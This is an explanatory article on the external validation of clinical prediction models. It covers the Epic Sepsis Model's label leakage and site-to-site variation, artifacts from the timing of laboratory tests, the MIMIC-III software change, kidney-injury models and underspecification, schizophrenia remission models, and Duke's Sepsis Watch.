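Because many hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, several groups have been able to test it on patients whom its developer never saw. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. The developer, Epic Systems, sells electronic record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

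Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives. An alert is therefore most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Label leakage would defeat the alert's purpose, because doctors learn nothing new from a score that rises only after they have ordered antibiotics.

### Version 1 and the Michigan test

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, meaning that training keeps the weights close to zero to limit overfitting. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic built it on pooled data from three health organizations and included antibiotics among the inputs. The model scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert, and Epic suggests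 a value between 5 and 8.

The sepsis label also depended on what clinicians did. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

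Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Their definition of sepsis was closer than Epic's to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

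*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's sensitivity in that study as 33% at a threshold of 6, and its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert) as 83%. Out of every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of those and missed 44, and it flagged about 160 patients without sepsis. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

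Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. When Becker's Hospital Review asked about the false alarms for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

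Because of that disagreement, the drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 doesn't measure how well the model performs at new hospitals. The Michigan team changed the definition of sepsis and the moment of onset as well as the hospital.

### Nine hospitals

A later study applied version 1 to more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from the study's researchers.

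| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

A higher sepsis rate can't lower the AUROC by itself, but the researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. Much of the link between higher sepsis rates and lower AUROCs comes from hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, the AUROC is hardly related to the sepsis rate, and the model did worse at hospital H than at three hospitals with more sepsis.

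The same model can be nearly useless at one hospital and moderately good at another. Differences in patients probably explain some of this gap. Differences in how early doctors order tests and antibiotics could also contribute, and the sepsis rates don't rule that out.

### Scores from before the first order

Kamran and colleagues tested directly whether version 1 relied on clinicians' suspicions. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

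For each patient with sepsis, the researchers found when the patient met either the CDC's criteria or Medicare's. They then looked for the earliest sign that staff suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to judge how severe sepsis is). In 84.8% of cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

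The researchers calculated the AUROC from each patient's highest score before a cut-off, then repeated the calculation with earlier cut-offs. For example, a patient might score 2 and 4 in the morning. A doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics at 11:00, the score rises to 20, the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 14:00, and the score reaches 60 that evening. The patient's highest score is 60 if all scores count, 20 if only those before 14:00 count, and 4 if only those before the doctor's order count. With a threshold of 6, the case counts as detected in the first two calculations but not in the third.

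| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has no clinical meaning because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The 0.62 is consistent with the 2021 result from the same hospital. With the earliest cut-off, the model did no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged before any order, 5% developed sepsis, about the same rate as among all hospitalizations.

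However, the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 may also have occurred because an earlier cut-off leaves less information in the record, which would make prediction harder for any model. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders by the time they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment.

Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they split the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders recorded when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the sepsis criteria were met, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. Second, they built a comparison model, also a penalized logistic regression, that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment.

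The comparison model lost 0.09 and Epic's lost 0.15. If predicting earlier lowered both models' scores by the same amount, Epic's reliance on what clinicians had ordered would account for the remaining 0.06 or so. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways and nursing scores also contain human judgement. But it suggests that clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, reflected in their orders, caused less than half of the drop in Epic's score.

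Taking each patient's highest score also affects the AUROC. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while those without it stayed a median of 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, a typical sepsis patient has about 15 chances of a high score and a typical patient without sepsis has about 260. This lowers the AUROC and may help explain why it was slightly below 0.5.

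Kamran and colleagues suspect the antibiotic input. This is reasonable, because a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis usually has no antibiotic order for the model to use. Doctors' suspicions may also reach the model in other ways, though. When the team applied the cut-off for one kind of order at a time, blood cultures caused the largest drop, to 0.53, and fluids the smallest, to 0.61. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. The Michigan team did not refit the model without the antibiotic input, so how much that input contributed is unknown.

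### What the alerts did on the wards

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 of the model in Houston, where it was sending live alerts. Of 145,885 emergency visits in 2023, 7,183 had an alert. Only 7.6% of those patients developed sepsis within the next six hours, and the alerts caught 14.7% of the cases in that window.

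Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raises the positive predictive value to 31.4% and the sensitivity to 41.5%. But in half of the cases with both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Live alerts may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

The number of alerts can change even when the model ranks patients as well as before. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021) reports that alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though cancelled elective surgeries had left the hospitals with fewer patients. Kamran and colleagues cite work showing that the model's discrimination was about as good in patients with COVID-19 as in those without it. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed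 the extra workload.

A weak model can still help patients if it prompts staff to act. In a randomized trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose clinicians could see Epic's warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. The trial predates version 2, and it is good evidence that alerts can be useful in an emergency department, but the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues report that the odds of dying from sepsis at another hospital fell by 44% after staff began receiving alerts. However, that study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so greater awareness of sepsis could have added milder cases to the later group.

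### The pooled result and Epic's reply

Patel and colleagues combined the outside tests of several Epic models, covering 22 studies and more than 2.3 million patients. They put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, which lies entirely below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Other Epic models also did worse than Epic had reported:

| Epic model | Pooled AUROC | AUROC that Epic reported |
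|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The sepsis average combines three studies with 922,754 patients in total: the 2021 Michigan test, the test by Kamran and colleagues, and the nine-hospital study. The first two covered the same Michigan hospital in overlapping periods, so there is less independent evidence than the total suggests, and the average probably counts many hospitalizations twice. Patel and colleagues found that almost all the variation in the results (99.7%) reflected real differences between sites rather than chance, so a hospital can't assume that its own AUROC would be near 0.65.

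In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models, and that researchers had since validated the current sepsis model at four health systems. The first claim is correct for sepsis, since all three studies tested version 1.

### Version 2

Epic told Becker's that it had started work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. It released version 2 in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

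Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can refit it to their own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to do so. Version 2 is also trained to predict a different label, Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both signs of failing organs and a suspected infection. In hospital records, a suspected infection usually means that a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics.

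Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had refitted it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They counted only scores from before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. In a second analysis, they moved this cut-off time to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, if that came earlier. To compare the sites, they set the score threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

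| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

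Moving the cut-off to the first order lowered performance by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning time before that order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

These results are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because Wong and colleagues included people who visited the emergency department and went home, and they used a different definition of sepsis. Version 1 was still running silently at the four sites, and it reached 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients as the new version. The new version did better at every site, but a good part of the apparent increase from 0.63 to 0.92 comes from differences between the tests.

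Because the thresholds vary so widely, hospitals that install the model have to choose one using their own patients, and even then most alerts will be false. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. Dutta and colleagues also point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores if a complete blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and the alert would have caught about 42% of all cases. Few of the excluded patients could have had much warning, since their sepsis was present almost from the start.

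### Medicines and clinicians' orders in version 2

STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, from internal Epic documents, that version 2 relies less on antibiotic orders, but it may still use them. Dutta and colleagues list "medication administration" among the inputs but don't say which medicines. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic started with 900 candidate variables and that the model has 66 features, but doesn't name the medicines either. Epic gives the full details only to its customers. The studies therefore show that version 2 still uses some medication data, but not whether this includes antibiotics.

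In the four-system study, where alerts were live, Wong and colleagues warned that the alerts could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running version 2 without showing clinicians the scores. They tested it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, after fitting it to the group's own earlier patients. The model still reached an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, which is indirect evidence that the effect of live alerts is unlikely to explain the good results elsewhere.

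Dutta and colleagues then repeated Kamran's test, counting only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. This did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. That result was almost certain, because they had already set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the ordinary and stricter cut-offs fell at nearly the same time. Under Medicare's definition, where onset depends on vital signs and organ function, the AUROC fell slightly.

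When the cut-off was a lactate test, which can come before a culture or antibiotics, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop is hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis. Another measure, which summarizes positive predictive value across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure tends to rise when a larger share of patients have the outcome, so the lactate analysis may have included a different mix of patients. At the four health systems, the lactate cut-off lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

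The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence that Epic reduced the leak. Wong and colleagues applied the same timing test to both versions, on the same patients, and report that only version 2 kept moderate performance. They could not show which change was responsible, because Epic changed the inputs, the label and the type of model at the same time.

The label still depends on clinicians in one way, because a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated never meets the Sepsis-3 definition in the records. If the model gives that patient a high score, the evaluation counts it as a false alarm. These studies can show that version 2 often warns before clinicians act, but not that it finds cases they would have missed altogether.

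### Definitions, patients and ways of scoring

Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. also show how much the AUROC of version 2 can change when researchers test the same model in different ways.

| What changes | Health system | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis: CDC, Sepsis-3 or Medicare | Mass General Brigham | 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 |
| Patients: everyone, or only those admitted from the emergency department | Mass General Brigham | 0.89 or 0.75 |
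| Scoring: one result per patient, or one per prediction | Tufts Medicine | 0.86 or 0.62 |

The three definitions of sepsis cover different patients. Medicare's definition covered 1.2% of encounters at Mass General Brigham, the CDC's 2.0% and Sepsis-3 2.9%. The CDC's definition requires both organ failure and several days of antibiotics, while Medicare's starts from signs such as fever and a fast heart rate. The model did best on Medicare's definition, even though Epic had trained it on Sepsis-3.

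The choice of patients matters because 68% of the people in this study went home from the emergency department. Most of them were at very low risk, and a model can easily rank a sepsis patient above someone with a sprained ankle. Among patients without sepsis, roughly 39,000 were admitted from the emergency department and 135,000 went home. If admitted sepsis patients outrank, on average, 75% of those admitted without sepsis and, say, 95% of those sent home, the AUROC over both groups is about 0.9. Among admitted patients alone, whom ward doctors treat, it is still 0.75. The choice of patients also helps explain why the model did best at Emory and MetroHealth in the four-system results, since more of the sepsis there began in the emergency department.

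Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where version 2 ran silently and without local refitting. In the per-patient analysis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay for patients who never had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, and a threshold of 25 produced six false alerts for every true one.

That method ignores some false alarms. If a patient's score passes 25 on Monday, falls, and rises again on Thursday just before sepsis begins, only Thursday's alert counts, even though a nurse would have had to respond on Monday too. In the per-prediction analysis, Tuttle and colleagues instead took the highest score from the previous two hours, for every hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they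 simulated a hospital that mutes alerts for eight hours after each one, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, possibly because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

Wong and colleagues also scored each prediction, looking 12 hours ahead, but got a higher AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. Their sites had refitted the model, which may have helped. Tuttle and colleagues probably also got a lower figure because they averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission. Half of the patients without sepsis had left within 4.7 hours, so for most of those hours the model was ranking patients who were ill enough to stay.

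## Research models carried to other hospitals, trials and years

Epic tells only its customers exactly what goes into its sepsis model, so outside researchers could test the model but not examine its components. Groups that build their own models can also recode or remove a feature, refit the model and compare the two versions on the same patients.

### The hour of a blood test

Test orders that predict death, like the flag at the invented hospital A, are common in real records. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 types of laboratory test at two large Boston hospitals. Their data covered 669,452 patients seen between July 2005 and July 2006. The outcome was whether the records showed each patient alive in July 2009.

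The researchers first checked whether having an order for a test, regardless of its result, predicted survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. It did for 233 of the tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients with an order were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive. Those 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

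Next, they compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type. They fitted one GAM with the result and another with the timing. Either the result or the timing improved predictions for 174 types of test, and in 118 of these (68%) the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

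Low and high white blood cell counts can both be signs of serious illness, yet patients with either result at 4 pm survived more often than patients with a normal count at 4 am. The survival rates were 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high counts at 4 pm, compared with 85.4% for normal counts at 4 am. When a test was repeated within a day and the repeat was normal, only 78.9% of patients survived. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night and rarely repeat a test so soon unless they are worried.

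The risk associated with a 4 am blood test depends on when a hospital schedules its routine tests. Many hospitals collect blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Suppose that 80% of patients survive when a worried doctor orders their 4 am test, and 92% survive when the test is routine. At a hospital where worried doctors order 60% of the 4 am tests, about 85% of the patients tested at that hour survive. At another hospital, where routine collection starts at 4 am and worried doctors order only 10% of the tests at that hour, about 91% survive. A model from the first hospital would predict a 15% risk of death for patients tested at 4 am at the second, where the actual risk is about 9%.

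Agniel and colleagues wrote that such a survival model might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. They did not test this, because they pooled the two hospitals' records and had no third hospital. Their study shows that timing is a strong signal, but not that the signal changes elsewhere or that a model loses accuracy as a result. The models were also deliberately simple, and knowing the hour might add much less to one that included diagnoses and vital signs.

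Some of the timing effect may be biological, since certain blood values follow a daily rhythm. But researchers can also mistake the effects of testing patterns for biology. Researchers who saw blood glucose vary over 24 hours in critically ill patients first attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of the variation to more frequent testing of sicker patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists tests ordered on suspicion among its main sources of bias and includes control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

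### One hospital before and after a change of software

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record software in its intensive care units. The new system gave every measurement a new item number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

Researchers have built many models on these records, which are available in the MIMIC-III database. To protect privacy, the database shifts each patient's dates to a random point between 2100 and 2200, so most researchers can't train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. They split the patients at random instead, which puts records from both systems in the training set.

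Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to use the real admission years. For 21,877 first stays in intensive care, they used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die there. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

One version of the data kept the 181 laboratory results and vital signs under their raw item numbers. In another version, people with clinical knowledge grouped the items into 68 concepts, which put both heart rate items in the same column. The LSTM and GRU-D models in the table are neural networks that read the measurements hour by hour. The drop is the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later year.

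| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, concepts | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The usual random split overstated the random forest's performance on raw items. The model scored 0.82 with that split but averaged 0.76 when tested year by year, and its results varied widely between years. With concepts, it scored 0.86 with the random split and averaged 0.85 year by year.

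After the change, a patient's heart rate of 130 was recorded under item 220045 instead of item 211. The column for item 220045 had been empty throughout the training data, so the model had learned nothing from it. Yearly retraining was slow to help because the new records were a small part of the total. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data, and most of the other models were also slow to recover.

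The link between heart rate and death had not changed, so this looks more like a broken input than a spurious correlation. But the models also received a marker for whether staff had measured each item in a given hour. Before 2008, a missing heart rate could indicate how closely staff were watching a patient. Afterwards, item 211 was missing for everyone, including the sickest patients. This changed the risk associated with a missing value, which is a form of concept shift.

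This is one of the more complete demonstrations available because the raw models depended on the item numbers, the meaning of those columns changed on a known date, and replacing them with concepts removed most of the drop for three of the four models. The smaller number of columns can't fully explain the improvement, because Nestor and colleagues also compressed the raw items into 68 columns automatically, and those models did worse than the ones on raw items. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the missing measurements from that of the missing-value markers.

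The repair also took manual work that applies only to this database. An automatic method that grouped items by the medical terms in their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM still performed poorly.

Unlike the software change, a decade of changes in patients and care seems to have done little harm to performance. The random forest that used concepts kept an AUROC close to 0.85, although yearly retraining may have helped. A model can also lose calibration while its AUROC stays steady. In a nine-year study of kidney injury cited by Nestor and colleagues, models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks became less accurate.

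### A kidney model trained mostly on men

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often develops in hospital. In 2019, Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind published a neural network that predicts it up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). *Emerging early diagnostic methods for acute kidney injury* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 55.8% of cases, with two false alerts for every correct one.

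About 94% of the patients whose records were used to train DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney injury were men. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes how Jie Cao and colleagues there examined how well such a model works for women. They rebuilt parts of DeepMind's model as a set of 160 decision trees and tested it on 278,813 hospital stays at 118 VA hospitals and 165,359 stays at Michigan. It did worse for women than for men in both sets of stays.

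The team then added ten trees fitted to Michigan patients, about half of whom were presumably women. This improved predictions at Michigan and narrowed the gap between the sexes there. But when the team applied the extended model to VA patients, the gap was wider than before.

Cao and colleagues checked whether the model performed differently for women at the two health systems because the patients themselves differed. They matched women at Michigan with similar women at the VA, and the model's performance still differed. They think the VA may care for men and women differently in ways that affect the predictions. They reached this explanation by elimination, and matching can account only for characteristics in the records. The University of Michigan account does not name any particular care practice.

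A shortage of women in the training data would involve a spurious correlation only if the model also relied on a feature whose link to kidney injury differs between men and women, or between the VA and Michigan. Cao's comparison shows a gap in performance and makes patient mix a less likely explanation, but it does not identify such a feature. DOTmed, a trade news site, reports that the model overestimated women's risk in some circumstances, which suggests that calibration was part of the problem.

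The choice of performance measure can also create a gap like this. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* trained models on intensive care patients of one sex and tested them on the other. The study's main measure summarizes positive predictive value across thresholds, so it is lower for any group in which kidney injury is rarer, even if the model ranks that group's patients equally well. After the researchers corrected for the different rates, the models transferred well between men and women.

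Tests of other kidney models at several hospitals have had mixed results. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020) studied 495,971 admissions at the University of Chicago and two other health systems, and their risk score ranked patients about equally well in internal and external tests. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* tested a model from one American health system at five others and found that performance deteriorated between sites. All five had lower rates of kidney injury than the original system, but three had higher rates of moderate-to-severe injury. The patients also differed in age and ethnicity. With so many differences, it is hard to tell from a fall in performance which features were responsible.

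A model can lose less accuracy over time than it does when moved to another hospital. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) followed a model through successive variants of COVID-19. Its AUROC with the Omicron variant was 0.74, not significantly different from the earlier result. An index of calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12, with a confidence interval for Omicron of 0.04 to 0.47. The study concludes that the risk factors had not changed much, but the interval is so wide that calibration could have become much worse.

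### Fifteen equally good models

Chang and colleagues found that equally accurate GAMs could have contradictory curves. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether such hidden differences matter when the data change. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but rely on different features. Arbitrary choices then determine which of these models a developer gets, such as the choice of random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values.

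Researchers trained 15 versions of DeepMind's kidney model on VA medical records, using three types of neural network and five random seeds for each. All 15 did about equally well on held-out patients, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of positive predictive value across thresholds.

The researchers suspected that the models relied on hospital routines. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from changes in creatinine, which a blood test measures. Most VA patients have this test in the morning as part of a broad panel. Patients who need closer monitoring may also have it at other times, often as part of a smaller panel. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it are therefore clues to how worried the staff are.

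D'Amour and colleagues then moved each patient's measurements in the held-out records to a different time of day. Kidney injury was about equally common at all times of day, so a model that relied only on the patient's physical condition should have changed its predictions very little. In a second test, they shifted the times and also deleted every blood test outside a basic panel of seven.

Performance fell, and the 15 models no longer performed equally well, especially after both changes. Of two LSTM networks that differed only in their random seed, one changed its risk estimates far more than the other. Both networks' estimates also crossed their alert thresholds in many cases, upward or downward, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

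The predictions changed when the researchers changed the timing and choice of tests, which is direct evidence that the models used both. But the new conditions were artificial. No real hospital had moved its blood tests, and deleting the other results also removed some information about patients' health. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function itself varies over the day. So the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy the models would lose at a real hospital with different routines.

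In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out patients. The developers could apparently remove this suspect feature without losing accuracy, whereas hospital A in the invented example would lose accuracy by dropping the test-order flag. However, the remaining columns might still indicate the time of day, since the morning panel contains more tests, so a model trained without the timestamp could still rely on the routine.

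The results also suggest that an external validation may no longer hold once a developer retrains the model, even if only the random seed changes. The new version may do equally well on the developer's own data but rely more on local practices. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging many versions may not solve the problem, because some of them may generalize badly. They recommend testing models against the changes that matter for the planned use.

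### Schizophrenia models in unfamiliar trials

Models should transfer more easily between clinical trials, because trials follow written protocols and record the same measurements for each patient. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to predict whether each of 1,513 patients would have symptoms in remission by four weeks.

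The main model was an elastic net, a penalized regression that can set some weights to zero. It used 217 features, including symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood tests and whether the patient received the drug or a placebo. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Patients used for testing | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Models better than chance |
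|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The models' performance fell from 0.72 to 0.60 within the original trials because of overfitting, then to 0.54, little better than chance, when they were applied to another trial. Overfitting accounted for two-thirds of the total fall. Random forests and other definitions of improvement gave similar results.

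Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, since one trial enrolled teenagers and another older adults. They also suggest that the trials may not have collected the right data or enough of it, or that outcomes may depend on details of each trial. But the models did poorly even between the most similar trials. Chekroud told Psychiatric News that the models seemed to be learning the idiosyncrasies of small datasets.

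A later study supports that explanation more than the one about differences between trials. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argued that the earlier models had too many useless features for so few patients. They used data from 18 placebo-controlled trials, including all five from the earlier study, and kept only 33 features: 30 symptom scores, age, sex and whether the patient received an antipsychotic.

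The researchers trained models on samples of about the same size as before but mixed patients from all the trials, so that differences between trials could not explain a failure. They then added columns of random numbers to the data. The elastic net's balanced accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.54 with 184 added columns, and the random forest's fell from 0.61 to 0.53 with 104. Useless features could therefore reproduce the poor results without any change of population.

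With the 33 features alone, a combination of five models reached 0.60 after training on 384 patients and 0.63 after training on 4,384. It reached 0.68 on three further trials not used in training. The researchers also left out one of the 18 trials at a time, and in 16 cases the result was within the range expected from chance variation. These results make it unlikely that each trial is too different for a model to transfer.

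Even so, the predictions are weak. About 35% of the patients in the 18 trials went into remission. If sensitivity and specificity are both 63%, about 48% of the patients predicted to reach remission will do so. Remission means having mild scores on eight of the symptoms whose starting scores are inputs to the model, so patients who begin with milder symptoms need to improve less to reach it. This may explain part of the model's success. The pattern would transfer easily, but it would give a doctor little information about who benefits from the drug.

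Hieronymus and colleagues chose some of their features because of promising results in earlier and preliminary analyses, which may make the new results look slightly better than they should. All the trials tested risperidone or the closely related drug paliperidone, so they are more alike than ordinary clinics would be. Their study shows that overfitting can explain the failure of Chekroud's models, but it does not prove that those models contained no spurious correlations. Neither study identifies a feature whose relationship with remission changed between trials.

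Other psychosis models have lost between almost none and most of their advantage over chance in external tests. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people with first-episode psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 63.5% to 65.7% in these tests, similar to the 62.4% to 69% within each group. Models with only eight or nine features did about as well.

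*Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* reviews models that predict outcomes such as work and quality of life. Performance fell in all four studies that tested a model externally. One model lost only 2.3% of its accuracy, while another's balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3%.

### Sepsis models in new emergency departments

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is a neural network that calculates emergency patients' risk of sepsis from data such as vital signs and medicines. Its developers first studied it at their own hospital and wrote in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that future work would have to test it elsewhere. They also warned that alerts could create a feedback loop by leading doctors to treat patients who would never have developed sepsis, with those treatments then entering the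 data for the next version.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch at Summa Health, a community health system with four emergency departments. The data covered 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, so the model ranked patients by sepsis risk very well outside a large university hospital.

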